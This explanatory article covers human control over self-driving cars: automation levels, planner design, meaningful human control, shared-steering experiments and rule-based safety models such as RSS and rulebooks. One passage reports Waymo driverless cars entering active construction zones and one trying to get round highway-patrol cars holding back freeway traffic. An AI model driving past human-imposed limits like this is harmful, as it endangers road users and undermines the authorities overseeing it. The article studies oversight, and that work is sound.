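# Human oversight and machine judgement in self-driving cars

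## How a self-driving car decides, and where a person can enter

A self-driving car has software that can do some or all of the driving in place of a person. Trials go back to the 1950s, and since 2020 paying passengers have been able to ride in taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, first in Phoenix and now in many cities. Most of this driving consists of things that raise no question of judgement, such as keeping in lane, stopping at red lights and letting pedestrians cross. Disagreement starts where a good driver would have to weigh one thing against another.

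A driverless taxi is travelling along a two-lane street with a solid centre line. A delivery van has stopped ahead with its hazard lights on, and the taxi can pass only by crossing the line into the oncoming lane. A human driver would probably wait a moment, check that the other lane was clear and go round. Many traffic codes allow this when something blocks the road, but they leave the driver to judge whether a van that may move off in a minute counts as a blockage. Should the taxi's decision come from a rule that engineers wrote beforehand, a person whom the car contacts, or the trained model that is already steering?

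For most of its history, traffic law was written on the assumption that every vehicle had a driver. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) cites the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, under which every moving vehicle "shall have a driver", to show how deep this assumption runs.

### The driving task, and who has to watch the road

The driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. It doesn't include choosing the destination, which a taxi passenger does without driving. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. It works only under the operating conditions its makers designed it for, meaning certain roads, speeds, weather and areas (the industry's term is "operational design domain"). A robotaxi may be competent in central Phoenix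 at night but unsuited to a snowy mountain pass.

When the system cannot continue, because a sensor has failed or the weather has worsened, it must bring the car to a safe stop, usually parked out of traffic. The industry calls this the "minimal risk condition". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, reviewed US federal and state documents from 2012 to 2018 and found that states willing to let a car run without a human aboard usually wanted it to be capable of such a stop, particularly after a malfunction.

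The van is a different problem because the taxi has a workable path but lacks permission to take it. Nothing has failed, and the street is within the taxi's operating conditions.

How much of the driving task a person keeps depends on the level of automation. SAE International, a standards body, published a scale of six levels in 2014 and has since revised it.

| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot continue |
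|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person and system, one function each | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, within its operating conditions | System | System, by making a safe stop |
| 5 | System, everywhere | System | System |

At level 2 the person must watch the road the whole time, even if the car is doing all the steering and braking. At level 3 the person may look away but has to take over on request. At level 4 nobody has to watch, and if no one responds to a request, or no one is there to respond, the system stops the car by itself. Chesterman calls the step from level 2 to level 3 an inflection point. It matters a good deal for liability because the job of watching the road passes from the person to the machine.

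The levels describe who has the duty to watch, but that person does not always watch. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Chesterman notes that this was in theory a level 2 car, with a safety driver whom Uber had hired to step in. The driver seems to have treated it as level 3. Police concluded that she had most likely been watching a streamed television show for the previous twenty minutes.

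Product names add to the confusion. Tesla sells private owners a level 2 feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and it uses software with nearly the same name to run taxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

### One decision, traced through two designs

A staged system decides what to do about the van by passing results from one piece of software to the next. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) provide new readings many times a second. Perception software turns these into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed: a stationary van 25 metres ahead, a car approaching in the other lane, a solid line on the left. Prediction software then estimates the probability of each thing an object might do. The van, for example, might pull away within ten seconds or stay for five minutes.

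Software called the planner then chooses the car's path and speed. It generates many candidate paths, scores them against the predicted futures and picks the best. Control software converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

A toy version of the scoring shows where the judgement about the line sits. Suppose the planner gives every path a cost

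$$J = d + 40c + 1000p$$

where $d$ is the expected delay in seconds, $c$ is 1 if the path crosses the solid line and 0 if it does not, and $p$ is the probability of a collision. (The numbers are invented, and a real planner weighs many more terms.) If the van will probably leave in 30 seconds, waiting costs 30. Crossing costs 40 for the line plus 1 for a collision risk of one in a thousand, so the taxi waits. If the van looks set to stay for a minute, waiting costs 60 and the taxi goes round. Now put an oncoming car close enough to raise the collision risk to 5%: crossing costs 90, and the taxi waits again.

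The number 40 reflects somebody's opinion about how much a solid line matters. An engineer could replace it with an absolute ban on crossing the line, and then the taxi would wait behind the van until the van left or a person intervened.

Investigators can often find the stage that went wrong because each stage produces an output that people can read. After the Tempe crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the software had detected Herzberg and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle with an uncertain path. At 1.3 seconds before impact, the software determined that the car needed emergency braking. But Uber had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic behaviour, and the design did not include an alert for the safety driver, so part of the explanation lay in choices people had made well before the drive.

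An end-to-end model does the same job with one trained network instead of separately written stages. It takes in sensor data and outputs a driving path for the next few seconds. The network may contain nothing that corresponds to the 40. If the taxi crosses the line, that is because training left the network with a tendency to produce such paths from such images, and this tendency is spread across a very large number of weights. Because there is no single number to raise, an engineer who wants the taxi to wait longer has to change the training and run it again, or add a safety check. A safety check is separate software that can veto or correct the planner's choice before the car acts.

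Staged systems also contain many trained networks, especially in perception, and their planners can be trained models too. The end-to-end design differs because it doesn't, by default, provide the intermediate results that people could inspect or overrule in a staged system.

Developers use two main methods to train driving behaviour, often one after the other.

Imitation learning trains a model to copy recorded human driving. The model proposes a path from the recorded sensor data, and training adjusts its weights to bring that path closer to the one the human driver took. A model trained this way will treat solid lines roughly as the recorded drivers did, with the same bad habits.

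Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error against a numerical reward that engineers define, such as points for progress and a large penalty for a collision. The model may find ways of driving that no human demonstrated, for instance through self-play, in which many copies practise against one another in simulation. But it will obey a solid line only to the extent that doing so increases its reward.

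### Five places where human judgement can enter

A person's judgement can reach the decision about the van at five points.

1. Training. People choose which recordings a model copies and what the reward pays for. This is cruder than it sounds: if they throw out every clip in which a driver crosses a solid line, the model also loses its examples of passing a stopped van properly.
2. Written rules. Engineers put a ban, a price or an exception into the planner or the safety check. They do this in advance, without having seen this particular van.
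3. Supervision from the seat. A driver at level 2, or a safety driver in a test car, can take the wheel and go round. This needs a wheel. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has neither steering wheel nor pedals, has carried the public in Austin since September 2026 and in Dallas since November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).
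4. Remote help. In remote assistance a distant worker looks at the scene and sends advice, such as that the taxi may cross, while the car keeps performing the driving task. In remote driving the distant person controls the car's movement directly.
5. Review afterwards. Engineers, investigators and regulators study what the car did and change what it, or the whole fleet, may do next.

Review after a ride comes too late to change that ride, but it can limit where driverless cars operate and put a person behind the wheel. For example, on 5 November 2026 three driverless cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove into a construction zone in California. The next day another tried to get round highway-patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless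 cars from California freeways, citing repeated entries into active work zones. Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in every market that had them and gave no end date, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian press report.

In an article comparing US policy on autonomous weapons with US policy on autonomous vehicles, Firlej and Taeihagh instead divide human control into direct and indirect kinds. Direct control acts on the machine while it runs. A person is "in the loop" when they drive throughout, and "on the loop" when the system drives and they can override it. Remote control can be either, depending on the technical set-up. People exercise indirect control, or control by design, beforehand through measures such as testing, legal compliance and data recorders. Indirect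 control also includes moral guidance for what a car should do when a crash is unavoidable, which the article calls control by "ethical code".

In this scheme, supervision from the seat is clearly on-the-loop control, and written rules come under design. The rest fit less closely. Training has no category of its own and could go under design, but an engineer who writes a rule states the judgement directly, while one who trains a model supplies examples or a reward and must then test the result. The scheme covers review mainly through equipment requirements, namely crash notification and a data recorder.

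Remote help is the worst fit. The article based it on a California rule that required companies to link their cars to remote operators, who would monitor several cars and take over if needed. Those operators could override the car, but a remote assistant who sends advice to a car that keeps driving itself may not be able to.

The "ethical code" category is also narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only inevitable accidents. It leaves out the stopped van, which threatens no one, although a taxi will meet many more stopped vans than unavoidable crashes. If human judgement is to enter through written rules, most of the work will be writing exceptions for routine cases like this.

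Firlej and Taeihagh themselves point out a further limit. They imagine a weapon whose operator may veto an attack but has very little time to do so, and they ask whether a human really controls it. Giving a person a formal role does not guarantee that they can carry it out. The same doubt applies to a safety driver with a second or two to react.

People who argue about the van fall into roughly three groups. The first would keep a person in control, in the car or remotely, because a person can understand why an exception is justified and can answer for it. The second would write human judgement into the software, so that the car follows reasons that people worked out beforehand and others can check. The third would let the learned system decide, because they expect a model with far more driving practice than any person to handle the situation better than a fixed rule or a bored supervisor.

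Most real systems mix these. One taxi can have a trained planner, a safety check with hard limits and a link to a remote worker, and engineers may study its logs the next morning. Firlej and Taeihagh describe California's approach at the time as a mixture too, combining design requirements with human control as a last resort. So the disagreement is mostly about which part takes priority. Someone has to decide whether the rule about the line can override the model, whether a remote worker can lift the rule, and what the taxi does if the worker is slow to answer.

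### Who runs cars without a driver in late 2026

Waymo leads in the United States. At the end of October it was operating in 15 American cities, with London and Tokyo planned, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Earlier in the year it had reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch. By the company's own count, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June. Data from California's utilities regulator show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in that state in September, which Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates is about 357,000 a week. Tesla is growing quickly from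 a smaller base, mostly in Texas and Florida. It claims 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes supervised driving. In mid-November, 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymo cars were registered for driverless operation in Texas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), but a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Outside the United States, the Chinese company Baidu runs fully driverless rides in Shenzhen and Dubai under the name Apollo Go. Baidu (2026) gives the service a footprint of 30 cities, which seems to include places such as London where it is still testing. Uber (2026) expects to have about 700 of other companies' driverless cars on its ride-hailing app by the end of the year; for scale, it reports 4.1 billion trips of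 all kinds in a single quarter.

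## The case for keeping a person in control

Nobody aboard a driverless taxi is driving it, so anyone who wants a person kept in control of such a car has to say what control means. The obvious answer is having a person's hands on a steering wheel. Engineers who defend this answer do so because they think a person and a machine drive better together than either would alone. Philosophers have given a more demanding answer, which doesn't mention the wheel. People often confuse the two arguments, which call for different car designs.

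### Control as responsiveness to reasons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but they lacked a detailed account of what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition that engineers could design both cars and weapons to meet.

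Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their own actions. On that account, a person controls an action if the process that produced it is the person's own and would have responded to a strong reason to act otherwise. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street may know that he ought to go out and help, but the phobia stops him from acting on that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the process to include machines. If somebody acts through an automated car, the car's software is part of the process that produces the action, and both requirements apply to it.

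Responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, under which the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and people must be able to verify that it does. The system doesn't have to understand anything. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would do if circumstances were different. For example, one image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. So a long run of correct outputs doesn't satisfy the condition if the outputs don't depend on the relevant reasons.

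The idea of ownership becomes the tracing condition, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates as a requirement that at least one person who designs or interacts with the system must properly understand, both morally and technically, how it behaves and what effects it may have. That person need not be in command during the accident. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person.

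With automation, tracing responsibility can involve several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. Pilots normally obey the system in split-second emergencies but can override it. The pilot ought to check beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he should. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, that person may be responsible.

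On this account, a person needs more than to be present to have control. Someone at the controls may only press a button when a light goes on, or may have the power to intervene but lack the information to use it well.

### A car that passes a cyclist too closely

Suppose a level 2 car, whose driver must watch the road, overtakes a cyclist on a narrow street. It leaves a gap of 70 centimetres, and the cyclist nearly falls.

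Applying the tracking condition means asking what the car would have done in slightly different scenes, such as whether it would have left more room if the cyclist had been wobbling, or waited behind her if an oncoming lorry had made a wide pass impossible. If it holds the same line whatever the cyclist does, it is not tracking her safety. It also fails the condition if it usually leaves plenty of room only because the cyclists in its training data rode in marked cycle lanes and the model learned to keep away from the paint, much as the model in the husky example relied on snow.

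Another difficulty is whose reasons count. The driver may have been in a hurry and happy with 70 centimetres. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and accept that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control could serve bad ends. Putting the cyclist's claim above the driver's therefore requires a moral judgement or a traffic law in addition to the definition.

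For tracing, one looks for a person who understood that the car passes cyclists this closely and what that could do to them. An engineer who set the margin, knew what it would mean on narrow roads and accepted that she would have to answer for it would qualify. So might a driver who had watched the car do the same thing twice that week and had switched the system on again, much like the man who drinks before driving. A driver who had collected the car that morning and received no warning would not. If the margin emerged from the training of an end-to-end model, and nobody at the company had examined how the model behaves around cyclists, the search could end without finding anyone. Tracing would then fail even though a driver had been sitting behind the wheel the whole time. (Courts may still hold somebody liable, which is a separate matter.)

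### Fridman's argument for sharing the driving

In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Fridman (2019), then a researcher at MIT, makes an engineering case for keeping the driver in control. He argues that driving is very hard, that people do it very well, and that engineers can get people and automation to work together if they treat that as the main problem. He thought most work on self-driving cars assumed instead that driving is easy, that people are bad at it, and that people and automation don't mix well.

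Fridman argued that a car that drives alone has to cope with the last 1% of strange situations, so its mapping, perception and planning must all be "exceptional". If a driver shares the work, these parts only need to be "good", because the person covers the rest, but the car has to be exceptional at sensing the driver, communicating with them and adapting to them. He favoured sharing the work because he thought solving driving perfectly was much harder than managing a person's trust and attention perfectly.

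He sets out seven design principles and built a prototype to try them.

- The driver stays in the loop and keeps responsibility for the car, even when the software does much of the steering and braking.
- The car watches its driver as carefully as it watches the road. The prototype estimated where the driver was looking, how mentally loaded they were and what they were doing, 30 times a second.
- Perception software exists to inform the driver, so engineers judge it by more than whether it could navigate alone.
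- The car shows its own flaws, a principle Fridman calls "imperfect by design". He reports that simply displaying the world as the software represented it worked better than warnings.
- Each car adapts to its own driver by imitation learning, so that over time it drives more like that person. Fridman compares the driver to someone who trains a horse and is partly answerable for how it behaves.

The other two principles are to learn from data in every component and to judge the car as a whole, by safety and enjoyment together.

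On the narrow street, such a car would show whether it had detected the cyclist, and its estimate of the risk would rise if the driver was looking at a phone. Personalisation is more worrying here, because a driver who habitually squeezes past cyclists would teach the car to do the same. The car would then track the driver's reasons while putting cyclists at risk.

Fridman describes a prototype but reports no trial comparing it with an ordinary or driverless car. He asserts that people are great drivers without measuring how well they drive. Part of his bet also looks wrong now, since Waymo carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Solving the driving task well enough seems to have been easier than he expected when a company chooses the operating conditions. His argument is stronger for cars that people own, most of which still need a driver who watches the road.

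### Two ways to divide the steering

Fridman's term "shared autonomy" covers more than one arrangement. In his prototype, the driver and the software pass control back and forth, by voice command or when the driver turns the wheel. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, would call that traded control. They use Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 distinction between traded control, in which the person and the computer do the same task at different times, and shared control, in which they do it at the same time.

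The commonest form of sharing in a car is haptic shared control, in which a motor applies force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. A simplified version of the total turning force (torque) on the wheel is

$$T = T_d + k(\theta^* - \theta)$$

where $T_d$ is the driver's torque, $\theta$ is the present angle of the wheel, $\theta^*$ is the angle the software has calculated, and $k$ sets how strongly the motor pulls towards it. If the driver already holds the wheel at the calculated angle, the second term is zero and she feels nothing. If she steers wider to give the cyclist room, the wheel pushes back, harder the further she goes, but the car still follows the wheel. With a large $k$ the guidance is strong and tiring to overrule. With a small one the driver does most of the steering.

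Under traded control, the driver and the software take turns steering, so they don't work against each other. When the driver turns the wheel firmly enough, the software disengages and she steers alone until it re-engages.

### Should the driver's hands stay on the wheel?

The three authors debated this in front of their students for ten years before writing it down. They agree on the problems, and de Winter lists six that affect people who supervise automation. Supervisors lose track of the road or of what the system is doing, their skills fade, their workload swings between boredom and panic, they take more risks, they rely on the system too much, or they get annoyed and switch it off.

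Abbink blames traded control for all six. When control is shared, the driver feels the software's steering through the wheel, so she notices at once when it starts to go wrong, and her hands are already on the wheel. He cites a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who were sharing control stayed on the road, while those who had handed it over took it back too late. He argues that airlines can trade control because they select and train their pilots, put two in each cockpit and usually have far more time to react. Drivers are mostly amateurs, and the margins for error on a road are much smaller.

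De Winter replies that sharing control brings very little benefit. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road strayed on average 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre when steering alone and 7.4 with haptic guidance, but they drove faster with the guidance, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. He adds that the driver and the software will sometimes disagree, for example about changing lanes, and that drivers who dislike fighting the wheel will turn the system off.

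De Winter draws on a simulator study by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues in which a car had to swerve round a pedestrian, sometimes with automation that worked and sometimes with automation that steered into oncoming traffic. He assumes that real automation would work in 99% of emergencies and do the worst thing in the other 1%. Over 1,000 emergencies, he expects 10 collisions if the software steers alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

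The figure of 10 simply reflects the assumed 1% failure rate, because the simulated software always avoided the pedestrian when it was working, so it is not evidence of how often real software fails. The other two figures are more informative, since they show how much worse the results are when a car waits for the driver to steer in a split-second emergency. Abbink would exclude such cases, arguing that emergency systems do what no driver could do in time and that nobody relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter accuses him of choosing a definition that rules out the counterexample. Abbink has the stronger argument about the definition, because shared control was always meant for tasks that either the driver or the car could do alone. But a car that shares the road with cyclists and pedestrians will face emergencies, and in those it should probably not wait for its driver.

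Petermeijer takes a middle position and thinks the answer depends on how complicated the surroundings are. He would trade control on a motorway, where a system can give ten seconds' warning, and share it in busier places, where the system may fail without warning. In the hardest city traffic, he would have the driver steer alone. He presents this as a hypothesis, and notes that there is little evidence for Abbink's claim that keeping drivers' hands busy keeps them attentive. In a test-track study he cites, the software steered uncomfortably close to a parked car, and drivers preferred sharing control to trading it, even though the wheel resisted their corrections.

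Abbink wants control shared only as long as the driver is responsible when the automation fails. Once manufacturers accept that responsibility while the system is on, he thinks traded control is the best solution. His argument therefore covers most cars on sale today, but it gives no reason to put a driver back into a robotaxi whose operator is responsible for failures.

### What drivers felt and what they did

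*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), which Abbink also co-wrote, compared the two arrangements directly in an experiment. The 24 drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each sat in a fixed simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car drove itself at a steady 50 km/h along a two-lane rural road and repeatedly moved into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic. The drivers had no pedals and could only steer.

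After one trial of ordinary steering, each driver did four trials with haptic shared control and four with traded control, in random order. In the traded mode, a torque above 0.2 newton metres cut the software's steering to zero, and the software resumed steering only after the driver had eased off for more than a second. In every automated trial, the software failed to allow for a motorcyclist and, without warning the driver, steered towards a collision that only the driver could prevent.

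The researchers recorded reaction times, steering forces, how close the car came to a collision and several other measures. After each trial the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car had understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

Drivers performed better under shared control than under traded control. With traded control, their reactions were 1.33 standard deviations slower, their hardest push on the wheel was 0.57 standard deviations stronger, and the car came somewhat closer to hitting the motorcyclist. Drivers intervened more often when control was shared. Some of the difference in reaction times and interventions may be due to measurement, because the software detected drivers' responses differently in the two modes. The researchers found no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved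 or how much the driver and the software steered against each other.

The data confirmed only one of fifteen predictions about how drivers' ratings would relate to their behaviour. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood them. George and colleagues also expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions were significantly associated with a stronger feeling of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014).

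Shared control gave drivers both a stronger feeling of control and faster reactions. This counts against complacency as an explanation for the result, because if feeling in charge made people relax, their reactions should have been slower under shared control. The researchers suggest instead that drivers who react late have to turn the wheel further, and that a bigger turn makes them feel more in control. The study tested fifteen predictions, so a single result at this significance level could also be due to chance.

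If the finding holds up, it is a problem for anyone who would judge control by asking drivers. The set-up adds to the problem, because the software followed a recorded path and never adapted to anyone. The drivers who felt understood were responding to how lightly the wheel resisted them. A manufacturer could produce that feeling by tuning a motor, without tracking anyone's reasons.

The drivers also felt about equally responsible in both modes. Telling them beforehand that they had to supervise seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, even though the design may have limited what they could do. The sample was small, and every automated run put a motorcyclist in danger, which was bound to keep people more alert than an ordinary commute would.

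An earlier study of drivers on real roads found a similar gap between how drivers felt about the car and how well it drove. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reanalysed interviews with 99 people who were testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta. They searched for passages that mentioned both a manoeuvre and a feeling of safety or trust, then judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want. The counts below are totals for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

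| What the driver reported | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Every passage about feeling unsafe involved a car that had not done what the driver wanted. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers judged the car's behaviour from the same passages in which people complained about it. The 13 cases in the top row are more interesting. One driver felt safe because they kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, ready to overrule sudden braking. This is the kind of driver Fridman and Abbink have in mind. Others had stopped acting as a check on the car. They felt safe because they had decided that it drove better than they did, so they assumed it was right when it surprised them.

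### Could software satisfy the conditions by itself?

The tracking condition does not require a driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system can satisfy it without always following the operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people in the chain, such as designers or legislators. The review *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise says that tracking may never take the form of a direct human action. If a legislator wants cyclists to have room and a car reliably gives them room for that reason, the condition seems to be met even with nobody on board.

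Several researchers are now trying to build or test such cars. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) proposes basing guidelines for routine dilemmas on tracking rather than on rigid ethical rules. *CARE Drive* (2026) tests driving models that work from images and language by giving them explicit human reasons and checking whether their decisions change systematically. Suryana's dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), adds a software layer that evaluates the planner's candidate paths against human reasons and adjusts the car's behaviour without replacing its controller. Its case study is overtaking a cyclist.

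Defenders of the driver can answer that such a layer contains only the reasons somebody thought of beforehand. Suryana himself holds that designers need ways to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. Suppose the cyclist looks over her shoulder and waves the car on, or a child in a seat behind her is leaning out to one side. A person who had never met the situation would probably see at once that it mattered. The software would need to already include the gesture or the child among its reasons, or to have learned something close enough.

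The reply is that a person's ability to recognise a reason is of little use if they can't act on it. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that when a rule merely requires an operator, that person often has an incomplete picture and very little time, and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* raises the same problem for people who must supervise systems that work too fast for them to follow. The philosophical account can't settle how often drivers lapse in this way or how often software encounters a reason that nobody foresaw, because both are empirical questions.

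Tracing is harder to hand over to software because it requires a person who understands why the car acts as it does. That person may have done their work in an engineering office months before the ride. Suryana concludes from the simulator work that recorded behaviour can reveal something about tracking but is not enough to establish tracing. An inspector could watch a car overtake a thousand cyclists without error and still not know whether anyone at the company understood why it did so.

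In one of the propositions that accompany the dissertation, Suryana claims that an operator will go on feeling responsible only if the drive continuously seems potentially hazardous to them. If he is right, relying on the driver is difficult, because a car that is pleasant to supervise will weaken the sense of responsibility that was the reason for having a supervisor. Abbink's solution is to keep the driver steering, which means giving up the rest that many people buy automation for.

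## The case for writing human judgement into the software as rules

People who want that rest but still want human judgement to guide the car can have others make those judgements beforehand. On this view, engineers and regulators should decide how much room a car leaves a cyclist, or when it may cross a solid line, while they have time to think and argue. They should then write their decisions into the software as rules that other people can inspect.

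Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which similarly argued that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". An engineer who spends a month on the rule for passing cyclists can exercise more judgement than a driver who has a second to react.

Rules also make a car's behaviour easier to trace. If a car leaves cyclists 1.5 metres because an engineer wrote 1.5 into the software, an investigator can find out who chose the number and what they knew. A rule can also require behaviour that few drivers show. In a 2024 presentation, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, the chief executive and chief technology officer of the driving-technology company Mobileye, contrasted "rare & correct" with "common & incorrect". If most drivers roll through stop signs, a model trained by imitation will tend to roll through them too, but an engineer can write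 a rule that the car must stop.

### A following distance built from assumptions

Mobileye's own rules are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted a safety guarantee that didn't depend on test mileage. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car was a thousand times less likely than a human driver to have a fatal accident, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

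They began instead with the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who prepared for everything that other people might conceivably do could never leave the car park, so drivers make assumptions about how badly others will behave. RSS puts numbers on those assumptions and builds on five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
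2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way. A green light does not entitle a car to drive into someone stuck in the junction.
4. Take care where you cannot see.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The distance formula for the first rule comes from imagining a bad moment. Two cars are travelling in the same lane, the rear one at speed $v$ and the front one at speed $u$. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at a rate $B$, and stops after $u^2/(2B)$ metres. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, and the model supposes that it is still speeding up during that time, at a rate $a$. It therefore covers $v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ metres and reaches a speed of $v + \rho a$. Then it brakes at a rate of at least $b$, which takes at most another $(v+\rho a)^2/(2b)$ metres. To avoid a collision, the gap at the start must cover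 the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+\rho a)^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2B}$$

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing where the cars stop is enough because $b$ is smaller than $B$. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car slows down faster than the rear one, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

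Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, $a$ is 3 m/s² and $B$ is 8 m/s². If the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder, the safe distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If it must brake at 6 m/s² or harder, the third term falls to 38.5 and the safe distance to about 24 metres.

The value of $b$ is a decision about how hard the car must always be ready to brake. The brakes' specifications don't settle it, because a car in good condition can exceed either figure on a dry road. With a 24-metre gap, a car that could brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet surface would, in the worst case, hit the stopped car at about 45 km/h. With a 43-metre gap it would stop in time, but a lane full of five-metre cars spaced that far apart would carry about 1,500 an hour instead of 2,500. Choosing $b$ means choosing how much traffic to give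 up for protection against a rare event, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

The formula becomes a rule once the car has to act on it. When the gap falls below $d$, the car may accelerate at no more than $a$ during the response time, and must then brake at $b$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Because the gap was safe until that moment, the car always responds early enough. The same reasoning applies every time the gap becomes unsafe during the journey. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to prove that the rear car will never hit the front one, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than $B$. They extend the rules to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and conclude that there would be no collisions if everybody followed them.

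*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that the rule for cars following one another prevents collisions. The proof carries over to code compiled from the verified model. An end-to-end model contains no written rule to check in this way. But a theorem prover cannot establish whether 6 was a sensible value for $b$ on a wet road.

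### Ranking rules that conflict

The taxi behind the stopped van has a different problem. It must either cross the solid line or block the street, and it should do neither.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed settling such conflicts in advance with a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority. They used this approach on the self-driving cars of their employer, nuTonomy. Each possible outcome gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, so that a car with a good reason to speed does so as briefly as possible. If the ranking is complete, the software chooses between two outcomes by the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ. It takes the outcome with the lower score on that rule,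 regardless of how the two score on lower-ranked rules.

A small rulebook for the van could put collisions first, blockage second and the solid line third.

| What the taxi does | 1. Collides | 2. Stays blocked | 3. Crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits behind the van | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes round at once, into an oncoming car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lets the oncoming car pass, then goes round | 0 | 0 | 1 |

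The collision rule forbids going round the van immediately, and the blockage rule forbids waiting for it to move. The taxi therefore lets the oncoming car pass and then crosses the line. If the engineers swap the second and third rules, the taxi stays behind the van until the van moves.

In the toy planner described earlier, a long enough wait outweighed the rule against crossing the line. Under a strict ranking, no wait can outweigh a higher rule. But if avoiding blockage ranks above staying within the line, the taxi will cross even when a van stops for only two seconds. Engineers can prevent this by counting the taxi as blocked only after, say, 30 seconds. They need a similar threshold for collision risk, because crossing is always slightly riskier than waiting. If the top rule compared exact probabilities, the taxi would never cross. With a ranking, engineers don't have to decide how many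 seconds of delay a collision is worth, but they still have to decide which delays and risks count as zero.

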